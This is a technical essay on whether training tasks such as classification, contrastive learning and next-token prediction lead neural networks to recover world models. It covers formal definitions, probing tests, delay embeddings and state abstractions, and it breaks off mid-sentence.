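# Learning world models through proxy tasks: classification, contrastive learning and next-token prediction as routes to representation

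## Background: proxy tasks, representations and the argument that links them to the world

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers over a large set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate vectors, which researchers call representations. These are often more useful than the outputs because they can be reused for other tasks. For example, a vector used to name the animal in a photograph may also be used to locate it.

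Some researchers hold that a representation can amount to a model of the world behind the data. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) assume that hidden variables generate the data, and say a network has learned a world model if its representation recovers those variables up to some simple change, such as a reordering. Training only teaches the network to name a category, match two views of a scene or predict a word, so any recovery of the hidden variables is a by-product. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence so far as mixed. Some studies find interpretable variables inside trained networks, while others report that language models do markedly worse on unfamiliar tasks.

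### An image and the variables behind it

Take an image of a single object on a plain background. Three things determine it: the object's position, its colour and its shape. These are the latent variables, so called because the network receives only pixels. Write z for the latent variables and x for the image. Then

x = g(z),

where g, the data-generating process, stands for everything that lies between the object and the pixel values, including the light, the lens and the sensor. A colour picture 64 pixels on a side is a list of 12,288 numbers, yet in this example two coordinates, a colour and a shape fix all of them.

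Theorists usually assume that two different settings of the latent variables never give the same image. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption, as does *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024). The assumption fails fairly often with real cameras, because one object may hide another, or a small cube nearby may fill the same pixels as a large one far away.

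The network has two parts. An encoder f computes the representation f(x), a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and a head, usually simple, turns that vector into the task's answer. After training, engineers who want the representation discard the head and keep the encoder.

### Proxy tasks, from words to images

A proxy task is a training task that researchers choose for the representation they hope it will produce, not for its answers. Word vectors are a clear early example. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) worked with the skip-gram, a model that learns to predict the words around each word in a text. They wanted the vector that the model assigns to each word, not the predictions. Those vectors turned out to have a regular geometry. For example, subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector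 for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result closer to the vector for Paris than to that of any other word.

Mikolov and colleagues needed only the word vectors, so they replaced the full prediction objective with negative sampling, which does not approximate the real word probabilities. The model only has to tell a true neighbouring word from a few random ones. With five random words for each true one in training, the vectors from negative sampling scored 59% on their analogy test. Those from noise-contrastive estimation, a related method that does approximate the probabilities, scored 53%.

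Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, applied the idea to images. They wrote that word prediction was just a "pretext" for learning good vectors, and they looked for a visual equivalent. Their network received two neighbouring patches of a photograph and had to pick which of eight possible positions the second occupied relative to the first. They reasoned that someone who recognises a cat's ear knows roughly where the rest of the cat must be, and that a network would have to learn something similar. The photograph supplies the right answer, so this kind of training, called self-supervised, needs no human labels. Other such tasks followed, and *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) lists filling in a missing patch, colouring a grey image, naming the angle of a rotated one and solving a jigsaw.

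*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced a more general method. A network encodes part of a signal, then has to pick the true continuation from a set that also contains random alternatives. The same method worked on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments.

People originally trained image classifiers because they wanted the labels. Classification became a proxy task when engineers began to reuse the encoders of trained classifiers. By 2015, as Doersch and colleagues describe, researchers already knew that a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and then retrained for object detection did better than one trained on the detection data alone.

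### Three losses with one form

A loss is the number that training pushes down. For classification, let y be the right label among K labels, and let the head hold one vector w_k for each label k. The score of label k is the inner product w_k · f(x): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax cross-entropy loss is

L = −log [ exp(w_y · f(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(x)) ],

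where the sum runs over all K labels. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Suppose that the labels are cube, ball and cone, that the object is a cube, and that the three scores are 2, 0 and −2. The exponentials are then about 7.39, 1 and 0.14, the cube gets a probability of about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. A network that gave all three labels the same score would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

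Contrastive learning starts from pairs. Let x be one photograph of the object and y⁺ a second photograph of the same object under different light. Let S be a set of N photographs, made up of y⁺ and N−1 random others. A second encoder e, which may share its weights with f, turns each photograph in S into a vector, and W is a matrix that training adjusts along with the encoders. The InfoNCE loss of van den Oord and colleagues is

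L = −log [ exp(e(y⁺)ᵀ W f(x)) / Σ_{y′ in S} exp(e(y′)ᵀ W f(x)) ].

In their experiments, x was the earlier part of a signal and y⁺ a later part, with a separate W for each distance ahead. They also showed that the best possible network gives a candidate y a score whose exponential is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), the factor by which knowing x multiplies the probability of y.

A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x be the text so far, V the vocabulary, and u_v a vector that the model learns for each token v. If the token that actually comes next is n, the loss is

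L = −log [ exp(u_n · f(x)) / Σ_{v in V} exp(u_v · f(x)) ],

averaged over every position in the training text. The object in the image can appear here too, through someone's description of it. Consider the text "The cube stood at the left edge. She slid it all the way across. It now stands at the". The likely next word is "right", a word that the text has not used so far, and its probability depends on the cube's position.

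Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that networks of all three kinds fit a single formula. Write u(y) for the vector of a candidate answer y, and S for the set of candidates. The probability that the network gives to y is

exp(f(x) · u(y)) / Σ_{y′ in S} exp(f(x) · u(y′)),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this value for the right answer. InfoNCE takes this form once the matrix W counts as part of the candidate's vector, so that u(y) = Wᵀe(y). The full skip-gram objective of 2013 already had the same shape, with an inner product of two word vectors in the numerator and a sum over the vocabulary below it.

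| Proxy task | Input x | Vector u(y) of a candidate | Candidate set S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | an image | one learned vector per label | all labels, the same for every image |
| Contrastive learning | one view of a scene | output of the second encoder, times a matrix | the matching view and random others, new each time |
| Next-token prediction | the text so far | one learned vector per token | the whole vocabulary, the same at every position |

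The tasks therefore differ mainly in their candidates, which determine how hard each task is. With three shape labels, the encoder has to sort images into three groups. When the candidates are random photographs, any property that distinguishes the matching view from the others is useful. The candidates also affect how much frequency matters. A language model has to give a high score to a word as common as "the", whereas InfoNCE samples false candidates in proportion to how often they occur, so the effect of frequency cancels out.

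The inner product also makes the log-odds between any two candidate answers a and b a linear function of the representation f(x). Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x) · (u(a) − u(b)). This linearity follows from the form of the head and applies only to the answers, so it does not yet establish that position, colour or shape is linear in the representation.

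### Two senses of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "world model" loosely defined, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Most of the confusion comes from two uses of the term.

In the dynamics sense, a world model predicts how the state of the world changes, usually given an action. This sense owes much to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network, without labels, to compress what happens in a game-like environment over space and time, then trained a small controller to act using that network. In the image example, such a model would take the current picture and a push to the left, and predict the object's next position or the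 next picture.

In the state sense, a world model is a representation from which a simple map recovers the current state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define it similarly in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and explicitly set aside the effects of actions. For the image, simple functions of f(x) give the object's position, colour and shape. Proxy tasks are mainly relevant to this sense, which is what "world model" means here unless another sense is given.

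A network can be a world model in one sense but not the other. The Shanghai team points out that a video generator may produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control because it loses track of hidden state, while a model with a good compact state may generate poor images. Ding and colleagues organise their survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), around much the same split. The two senses are easy to confuse because both can involve prediction, which is the purpose of a model in the dynamics sense but may be only the training signal for one in the state sense. A language model's next-token predictions are about text, and need not simulate what the text describes.

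### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a world model to come out of a proxy task runs as follows.

1. A small number of latent variables produce the data.
2. The right answers to the proxy task depend on those variables.
3. A network that answers well must therefore carry information about them.
4. Among the encodings that carry this information, training favours one in which the variables take a simple form.
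5. Such an encoding serves tasks on which nobody trained the network.

Premise 1 is an idealisation, though a reasonable one in many settings. Van den Oord and colleagues observe that an image may hold thousands of bits while a class label among 1,024 categories holds ten, so a few variables could matter far more than the rest. Outside toy examples, nobody can list all the variables. Li and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the world behind the data includes all the people who drew them with pen and paper. Any theorem about recovering "the" latent variables assumes that someone has already decided what they are.

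The dependence that premise 2 requires varies with the task. If the task is to name the shape, the right answer is the same for a red cube and a blue one, so the encoder can drop colour without losing accuracy. Van den Oord and colleagues note that the features of real classifiers transfer well to other classification problems but lack information about colour and number that a caption would need. They also trained networks on speech to predict different distances ahead, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify phones, the basic sounds of speech, from the resulting vectors. Accuracy was 28.5% when the network predicted only two steps, or 20 milliseconds, ahead, which is hardly better than the 27.6% for an untrained network. It rose to 64.6% when the network predicted twelve steps ahead. They explain that sound changes smoothly over very short spans, so a network can match a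 close target without identifying the phone it belongs to.

The answers to a proxy task can also depend on a variable other than the one the task was meant to teach. Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the relative position of two image patches. They left gaps between the patches and shifted each one at random, so that continuing lines and textures would not reveal the answer, but the network used colour fringes instead. A lens bends colours by different amounts, and in some cameras the green channel shrinks slightly towards the centre of the picture. The resulting fringes show where each patch lay relative to the lens, which is enough to work out the patches' relative position. To confirm this, the researchers trained a network to output a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing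 the centre, and suppressing the colour cue raised the error to 0.321. The fringes are a real product of how the photographs were taken, but they are unrelated to the objects in them.

Premise 3 is almost a matter of logic. The head receives only f(x), so two images with the same representation get the same answer. A network that answers correctly must therefore give images different representations whenever their right answers differ. For InfoNCE, van den Oord and colleagues show that the mutual information between the context's representation and the target, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other, is at least log N − L. A low loss L with many candidates N therefore guarantees that the representation contains information about the target. It does not guarantee that the representation captures variables that don't affect the answers, or that the information takes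 a particular form.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, premise 4, which low loss alone does not establish. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which the encoder is a lossless compression program such as PNG. Its output keeps all the information in the image, including position, colour and shape, yet a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the raw pixels. They also trained an encoder to make digit recognition hard for a linear classifier, using a type of network that is invertible by construction and so cannot lose information. The classifier's accuracy ended up below the pixel baseline of about 85%, while the mutual information remained at its maximum.

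Milder versions occur without sabotage. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier identified phones with 64.6% accuracy. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained directly on phone labels, so some of the information was in a form that the linear classifier could not use.

The argument holds only if something other than the amount of information favours the simple form, and some evidence suggests that something does. When Tschannen and colleagues trained their invertible networks with an ordinary contrastive loss, linear accuracy rose during training even though every setting of the weights preserved the same information. Simple scoring functions also gave better representations than powerful ones that estimated the information more tightly. Both results suggest that the preference comes from the design of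 the head and the encoder. Zhang and colleagues appeal to a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to settle on simpler functions among those that fit equally well. They need such a bias because a network that maps pixels straight to answers and one that first recovers the latent variables can both reach zero training error. Whether real training has the right bias, and for which tasks, is the least secure part of the argument.

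If premise 4 holds, premise 5 mostly follows. Suppose the object's horizontal position is a linear function of f(x). A new task, such as deciding whether the object is in the left half of the image, then needs only a few examples and a linear head. Reizinger and colleagues count the success of such linear readouts among the main facts a theory of representation should explain. Transfer also occurs when engineers retrain the whole network. Doersch and colleagues started an object detector from their patch-position network, which they had trained without labels, and raised the detector's average precision on VOC 2007, a standard test, from 39.8 to 46.3. Starting from a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels gave 54.2.

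The reverse inference is weaker. Good transfer does not by itself show that the encoder recovered any latent variables, because a detector can use edges, textures and typical object parts, which need not match any latent variable. A world model also doesn't help with every task. Zhang and colleagues remark that a representation organised around the meaning of an image may make it harder to predict the brightness of a particular pixel.

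## What counts as having learned a world model

A stricter test than transfer has to compare the representation with the latent variables themselves. Zhang and colleagues give one exact definition, in which a network has learned a world model if it recovers the latent variables up to a class of transformations. Li and colleagues give another, which requires a simple map from the network's internal state to a simplified picture of the world and adds conditions to exclude trivial cases.

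### Recovery up to a class of transforms

Let the latent variables z follow some probability distribution, and let x = g(z), where g is invertible. Choose a set 𝒯 of transforms, which are functions that turn one list of latent values into another. In the definition of Zhang and colleagues, an encoder f learns the world model up to 𝒯 if some T in 𝒯 satisfies

f(x) = T(z) for every z that can occur, with x = g(z).

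The same T has to work at every state with nonzero probability, so if the data never include a ball, f can output anything for states that contain one.

The choice of 𝒯 determines what the claim means. Ignoring colour and shape, suppose the object's horizontal position is 3 and its height is 5.

| Transforms allowed | A possible f(x) | What the claim amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| identity only | (3, 5) | f(x) lists the variables in their original order and units |
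| permutations | (5, 3) | each coordinate holds one variable, in an unknown order |
| invertible linear maps | (8, −2), the sum and the difference | each variable is a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear probe can find it |
| all invertible maps | (7, 1), from a random code book | different states have different representations |

We should not expect a representation f(x) to recover the world's variables exactly. The three proxy tasks do not determine which coordinate holds an object's height, or in what units, because their heads can absorb any invertible linear change in f(x). Recovery up to such a change is still useful. If the object moves in equal steps, the representation does too, and a linear head can use any variable.

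If any invertible map is allowed, the criterion requires almost nothing of a representation. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the minimum for a representation to contain enough information to solve every task. The raw image meets that minimum because g is invertible, and so does an encrypted copy of the image. An encoder that returned the image unchanged would therefore pass, if we ignore the number of coordinates.

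A claim to have recovered the latent variables is weaker if it allows any invertible map instead of only reorderings and sign flips, and the difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues treat each latent variable as a bit, because computers store everything as bits. Three bits have 8 possible states. There are 48 ways to reorder three bits and flip any of their signs, but 40,320 invertible maps from the 8 states to themselves. With ten bits, the first number is about 3.7 billion and the second has 2,640 digits.

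Allowing only a small class of transformations makes a claim of recovering the latent variables meaningful, but it does not make recovery possible. Zhang and colleagues cite a known result that the observed data alone cannot determine the latent variables up to a simple class of transformations, so any guarantee needs a further assumption.

### Two routes to the same picture

Li and colleagues start with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films a living room, and a network turns the pictures into motor commands. The world is simplified to a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. A person can look at the room and mark the position directly. Alternatively, the encoder can turn the camera's picture x into f(x), and a simple function can read the position from f(x). The network contains a world model if both methods always give the same result.

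In symbols, let w be the state of the world, g the observation process, m the function that simplifies the world, and r the function that reads the representation. The condition is

r(f(g(w))) = m(w) for every w.

Mathematicians draw such functions as arrows between spaces and say that the diagram commutes when the two routes agree.

Both r and m must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise one could pick any r, define m as r(f(g(w))), and make the equation true by construction. Even with a sensible m, success with a very complex r would show only that the encoder had not destroyed the information. Li and colleagues suggest using a linear function, the value of a single neuron, or a small network for r. For m, they suggest standard simple functions where the world is mathematical. Elsewhere they accept functions that a person can describe, which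 in practice often means asking human labellers.

Linear recovery implies that this diagram commutes. If f(x) = T(z) with T linear and invertible, then taking r to be the inverse of T gives r(f(x)) = z. The reverse does not hold, because the diagram may concern one aspect of the world and leave the rest of the representation unconstrained. The definition of Zhang and colleagues therefore requires recovering all of z, and recovering part of it does not count. An encoder that meets this definition is more useful, since every task that depends on z can start from the recovered variables. But the definition is harder to apply to a real encoder, which may have hundreds of coordinates and an unknown number of latent variables behind its data.

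Neither equation will hold exactly in a real network. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, but warn that a network that satisfies the equations only approximately may combine a world model with unrelated rules of thumb.

### Learned, emergent, causal, complete and local

A commuting diagram can still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues define five further terms.

A world model is *learned* if no function from the same simple class can read it directly from the input. This condition keeps training from getting credit for structure that was already in the data. For example, the average brightness of an image is a linear function of its pixels, so finding it in f(x) with a linear probe is no evidence that the encoder learned it. The comparison is harder to interpret when the input and the representation differ greatly in size, because a linear function of 12,288 pixels has far more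 parameters than one of 300 coordinates. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the encoder with a random function into the same space and checking whether a probe does as well.

A property that a network represents is *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. A network that names shapes must represent shape, so finding shape in its representation is expected. If the representation also encoded position, position would be emergent, because it can't be recovered from the shape's name. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

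A learned and emergent model may still not affect the network's output. Suppose the first half of f(x) holds the object's position, but the output head uses only the second half. A probe can find the position, but the position never affects the output. A world model is *causal* if its value determines some varying aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. Experimenters test this by editing the representation so that r gives a different value, then checking whether the output changes to match.

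A world model is *causally complete* if its value determines the network's entire output. If a robot's network had a causally complete floor plan, the plan alone would be enough to work out every motor command, so one could describe the network's head as a function of the plan. Li and colleagues think causal completeness is possible for networks that do small mathematical tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number, but unlikely for ChatGPT.

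The term *local* loosens the definition by requiring a world model to work only on some subset of world states. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who gave a language model descriptions of actions in a narrow domain and found evidence that it represented the resulting state. The experiment did not show that the same representation explained the model's behaviour on other text, and calling the world model local avoids that wider claim. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find only local world models in general-purpose systems.

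### A sentiment neuron and a lookup table

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. According to Li and colleagues, Radford's team found a single neuron that predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. Here r reads one coordinate, and m is a human label for the writer's attitude. The network wrote negative text when the team held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one, so the model is causal. It is not complete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

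Whether the neuron counts as having learned the model depends on what it is compared with. No single character of a review gives its sentiment, so the neuron passes if r and the alternatives to it can use only one coordinate. If they can use weighted sums of word counts, the answer is less clear, since words such as "terrible" and "excellent" reveal much of the tone. Under the recovery definition, the neuron doesn't count unless sentiment is the only latent variable and f(x) is that one neuron. That seems too strict for such a striking result, and is a good reason to want a definition that allows partial models.

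The opposite problem is a program that does its task perfectly without modeling anything. Li and colleagues imagine one that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. There are 986,410 ways to place up to nine marks in order on nine squares, so the table would fit easily on a phone. A program could also play perfectly by looking up the best move for each sequence in a similar table.

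If the internal state of the playing table is a row number, no linear function of it gives the board, so the table fails both definitions. But an engineer could represent the row as a vector with one coordinate per row, set to 1 for the current row and 0 for all others. A linear map from this vector can assign any board to any row, so a linear probe can recover the board perfectly. The vector also passes the causal test, because shifting the 1 to another row changes the program's move to one that suits the new board.

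The requirement that a world model be learned excludes cases where the board can be read directly from the input, as in tic-tac-toe. A game can be written as 81 numbers, one for each combination of nine turns and nine squares. A square holds an X exactly when a player chose it on turn 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, so adding the numbers for those turns shows where the Xs are, and the network doesn't have to learn to compute the board. This doesn't work in Othello, where a move can flip discs already on the board, which is one reason Othello is a better test.

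### Geography from word counts

Counting how often each word occurs near every other word in a large body of text, then compressing the counts to a few hundred numbers per word, produces vectors with much of the linear structure of trained word vectors, as Li and colleagues point out. That structure extends to geography. So when Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported linear representations of place and date inside language models, Li and colleagues held that more work was needed before the world model could be called learned.

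*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and the same kind of linear probe, but replaced the language model's activations with static word vectors, which stay the same for each word in every context. It represented each place name as the average of its words' vectors. On places held out from training, the probes explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 88% to 91% for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

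The language models' advantage is large, but Barenholtz found that it came mostly from putting places in the right country. Within a country, every representation ordered places poorly, which one would not expect of a map. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, rather than for the words in a name, matched a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found limited geographic information in language models, with more in larger ones, and suggested that models could derive it from indirect patterns of co-occurrence. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected in *muddles about models* that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is no substitute for a map. He noted that the extracted map placed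 dozens of cities in the Atlantic.

These results weaken the case for a sophisticated internal map, but they do not show that geography was in the network's input. A language model given the name "Lyon" receives a few tokens, not a table of counts. The counts are in the training text, and a learner had to compress them into vectors. Static word vectors also come from a proxy task, so one could just as well conclude that even a crude proxy task recovers part of the world's layout. The learned condition compares a representation with its input, while Barenholtz compares it with what a much weaker learner extracts from similar text, which is arguably more useful for language models.

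### Hidden variables in a window of readings

One photograph of a pendulum shows its angle, but it takes two in quick succession to show which way it is moving as well. Floris Takens proved a general version of this. Suppose that n variables evolve by a fixed smooth rule, and that an instrument records one number at each step. A window of 2n + 1 successive readings then determines the full state for almost any instrument, though not for one that always reads zero. *An Information Criterion for Inferring Coupling in Distributed Dynamical Systems* (2016) explains that the set of windows is equivalent to the set of states up to a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

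The raw window therefore recovers the hidden system up to smooth invertible maps, without a network. Li and colleagues conclude that if a network learns to predict the next reading and its representation is a smooth image of the hidden system, the same image was probably already in the input, so the result may be less impressive than it looks.

Takens's theorem does not promise a linear relation, however, and here the choice of class decides the matter. Take the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables p, q and s:

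dp/dt = 10(q − p), dq/dt = p(28 − s) − q, ds/dt = pq − (8/3)s.

If the instrument records only p, the first equation still gives q = p + (1/10) dp/dt. The difference between two close readings, divided by the time between them, approximates dp/dt, so q is nearly a linear function of the window of readings. Finding q in a network with a linear probe therefore does not show that the network learned anything new, because a linear probe could find q approximately in the readings themselves.

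The variable s, by contrast, cannot be recovered by any linear function of a window of readings, even with a constant added. Reversing the signs of p and q leaves all three equations unchanged, so a window and the same window with its signs reversed correspond to the same s. A linear function plus a constant can take equal values on every such pair only if it is constant, and s varies. If s can be read linearly from a network's activations, the network must have computed a nonlinear function of the window.

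Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, trained small networks to predict the next noisy reading of p, then trained decoders to recover the two hidden variables. They compared transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with state-space models, which carry a running summary of the past. Before any training, state-space models represented the hidden variables better because their design already preserves past readings. Training improved both kinds, and the transformers gradually narrowed the gap. Across networks, better linear decoding correlated with better prediction (coefficient 0.56). An untrained network is therefore an essential baseline, because only the improvement over it can be attributed to training.

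### Behaviour, simulation and Andreas's scale

Other researchers would test a system's behaviour rather than its internal state. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan distinguishes predicting well from understanding well, and his co-author Keyon Vafa illustrates the difference with Kepler and Newton. Both had models that predicted the planets' motion, but Newton's ideas also applied to new tasks. A behavioural test of this kind doesn't require access to the network's weights or a decision about which functions are simple.

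The weakness of judging by performance alone is that a lookup table for tic-tac-toe passes the test. Defenders can reply that such a table is possible only because the game is tiny. Nobody could store every possible game of chess, so a program that handles unseen positions must have something more compact than a table. This is a fair reply, but it does not identify what that something is. Li and colleagues look inside the network partly to learn whether good performance will last when the inputs change.

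The dynamics sense instead requires a world model to simulate the effects of actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) takes this requirement furthest, judging world models by eight capabilities drawn from physics engines, game engines and the simulated environments used to train agents. Such a model is useful for planning, but the requirement would rule out an image classifier, however well it represented the scene, because a classifier doesn't predict what an action does.

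Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, proposed a scale that covers most of these positions. Melanie Mitchell describes it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, using the solar system as an example. A lookup table, the lowest level, answers only a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

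Mitchell classes the geographic information in word vectors as a map. She tentatively counts a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story as an orrery, and knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. Li and colleagues present their definition as a version of the map, although Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, likens the board state inside an Othello network to an orrery. The two descriptions are compatible because r recovers the board at one moment, while the encoder computes a new board after each move.

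The scale rates a model by which questions it can be used to answer and how much work its user must do to get the answers, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Inside a network, the user is the head, or whatever later layers read the representation. Requiring r to be simple limits how much work that user can do.

### Who chooses the simple functions and the variables

Researchers still need to restrict the map r when they test a representation causally, by editing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, in which researchers match a network's internal state to the variables of an algorithm, swap part of that state between two inputs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that with unrestricted invertible maps, and under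 fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers.

In one task, Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models matched an algorithm for completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". With flexible enough maps, even models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy. A causal result therefore means little without a limit on the map. The map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which suggests that training does change the form of the information. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, so a fixed cut-off such as "linear" is partly a convention.

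The choice of variables is also a convention. One researcher may describe an object's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and another by its distance from the centre and its angle. Except at the centre, each pair determines the other. But an encoder that is linear in the first pair is not linear in the second, so the two researchers would reach opposite conclusions about the same network. The recovery definition takes the list z as given. The commuting diagram leaves the choice of m to the researcher, which makes the choice visible but favours variables that people can name, and a network could organise its representation around a quantity that nobody has named. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the general difficulty as a regress, in which the terms of any operational definition need defining in turn unless some are left undefined. In these two definitions, the undefined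 terms are the simple functions and the variables worth recovering.

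## What separates a world model from a task-specific feature

Suppose a researcher has decided to recover the position, colour and shape of a single object from its image. A network trained on one task may get every answer right without recovering these variables. It only needs a feature that works for that task, and such a feature can capture only part of a variable, mix several together, or merely correlate with the one that matters.

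### Partial, mixed and stand-in features

If the task is to name the object's colour, an encoder can compute the colour and nothing else. This feature matches a real variable and a linear head can read it, but it is partial because it carries no information about position or shape.

If the task is to say whether the object is red and in the left half of the image, a single number is enough, 1 for yes and 0 for no. This mixed feature depends on both colour and position but does not reliably identify either, since 0 could mean a blue object on the left, a blue one on the right or a red one on the right.

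A network can learn to rely on a stand-in for shape, such as the background. Suppose the training photographs show equal numbers of balls and cubes, with 95% of the balls on grass and 95% of the cubes on a table. A network that has to name the shape can be right 95% of the time by checking for green. If half the balls and half the cubes in new photographs are on grass, the same network is right half the time. Researchers call this reliance on a convenient cue shortcut learning. The colour fringes in the experiment by Doersch and colleagues were another such cue.

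These failures suggest three tests of a frozen encoder. The first is to train a new simple head for each of several questions and count how many can be answered from the encoder's output. The second is to change one variable at a time. If f(x) is linear in the latent variables, moving the object one unit to the left adds the same vector to f(x), whatever the object's colour. By contrast, moving the object across the middle flips the red-and-left number only if the object is red. No edit to that number can represent making the object blue without moving it. The third test is to change the task or the surroundings, for example by photographing the ball on the table.

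| What the encoder computes | Questions it can answer | Changing one variable at a time | New task or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | colour | only colour has an effect | works in a new room, fails on a question about position |
| "red and on the left" | that question | the effect of position depends on colour | fails on "red and on the right" |
| the background | shape, while the two go together | a new background changes the answer, a new object does not | fails in a new room |
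| position, colour and shape | any question about the three | each has its own fixed effect | works with a new head |

### The case for discarding information

A world model in this sense keeps far more than any one task needs, and statistical theory offers an ideal that points the other way. Let y be the right answer to the task. A representation f(x) is a sufficient statistic for y if it predicts y as well as the whole image does:

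p(y | f(x)) = p(y | x).

A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it. A minimal sufficient statistic therefore gives two images the same representation exactly when the answers have the same probabilities given either image.

Suppose the object can have 4 shapes, 8 colours and 64 positions, all equally likely and independent. The latent state then holds 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 bits. The minimal sufficient statistic for naming the shape has four values, so it holds 2 bits and omits the other 9.

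The information bottleneck turns this ideal into a quantity to minimise. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to deep learning in 2015. Writing I for mutual information and R for the representation, the quantity is

I(x; R) − β I(R; y).

The first term is the number of bits R keeps about the image, and β sets how many of those bits one bit about the answer offsets. Lower scores are better. With β = 5, an encoder that keeps only the shape scores 2 − 10 = −8, the lowest possible value. One that ignores the image scores 0, and one that keeps the whole latent state scores 11 − 10 = 1, so by this measure a complete world model is worse than no representation at all.

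In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) expect a representation limited to what the task requires to be more efficient and more robust. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to plan around the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles and pedestrians but can ignore the colour of the cars and the billboards along the road.

However, the bottleneck doesn't reliably prevent an encoder from relying on stand-ins. In the example of balls and cubes, the ideal encoder would drop the background, because a visible shape makes it redundant. But the bottleneck measures only the number of bits, not how hard they are to compute. Green is easier to detect than roundness, so an encoder may use the background instead. Ordinary training also differs from the ideal. The cross-entropy loss rewards an encoder for keeping what the answer depends on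 but doesn't penalize it for keeping other information, so a shape classifier might keep position as well. Li and colleagues look for this extra information when they ask whether a world model is emergent.

### A ladder of state abstractions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out in detail several intermediate standards between keeping only the answer and keeping everything. In this setting, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It learns to collect as much reward as possible. The optimal value V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it has to take action a first. A state abstraction is an encoder that may give several states the same representation.

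Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, describe three kinds of abstraction, each stricter than the one before:

- A *value-preserving* abstraction merges two states only if Q* is the same in both for every action. An agent that learns nothing but Q* can acquire one as a by-product.
- A *self-predictive* abstraction contains enough to predict, for any action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next representation.
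- An *observation-predictive* abstraction contains enough to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The agent must also be able to update it using only the latest action and observation.

Every observation-predictive abstraction is self-predictive, and every self-predictive one is value-preserving, but neither statement holds in reverse. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman related such abstractions in 2006 for environments the agent observes fully. Ni and colleagues extend the ordering to environments where the agent must rely on its history of observations.

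A self-predictive abstraction has to predict reward because otherwise the standard is trivial. An encoder that gives every state the same vector can predict its own next output perfectly. Ni and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need to learn the reward separately if its representation z already gives Q* and predicts the next representation z′. The reward then follows by subtraction:

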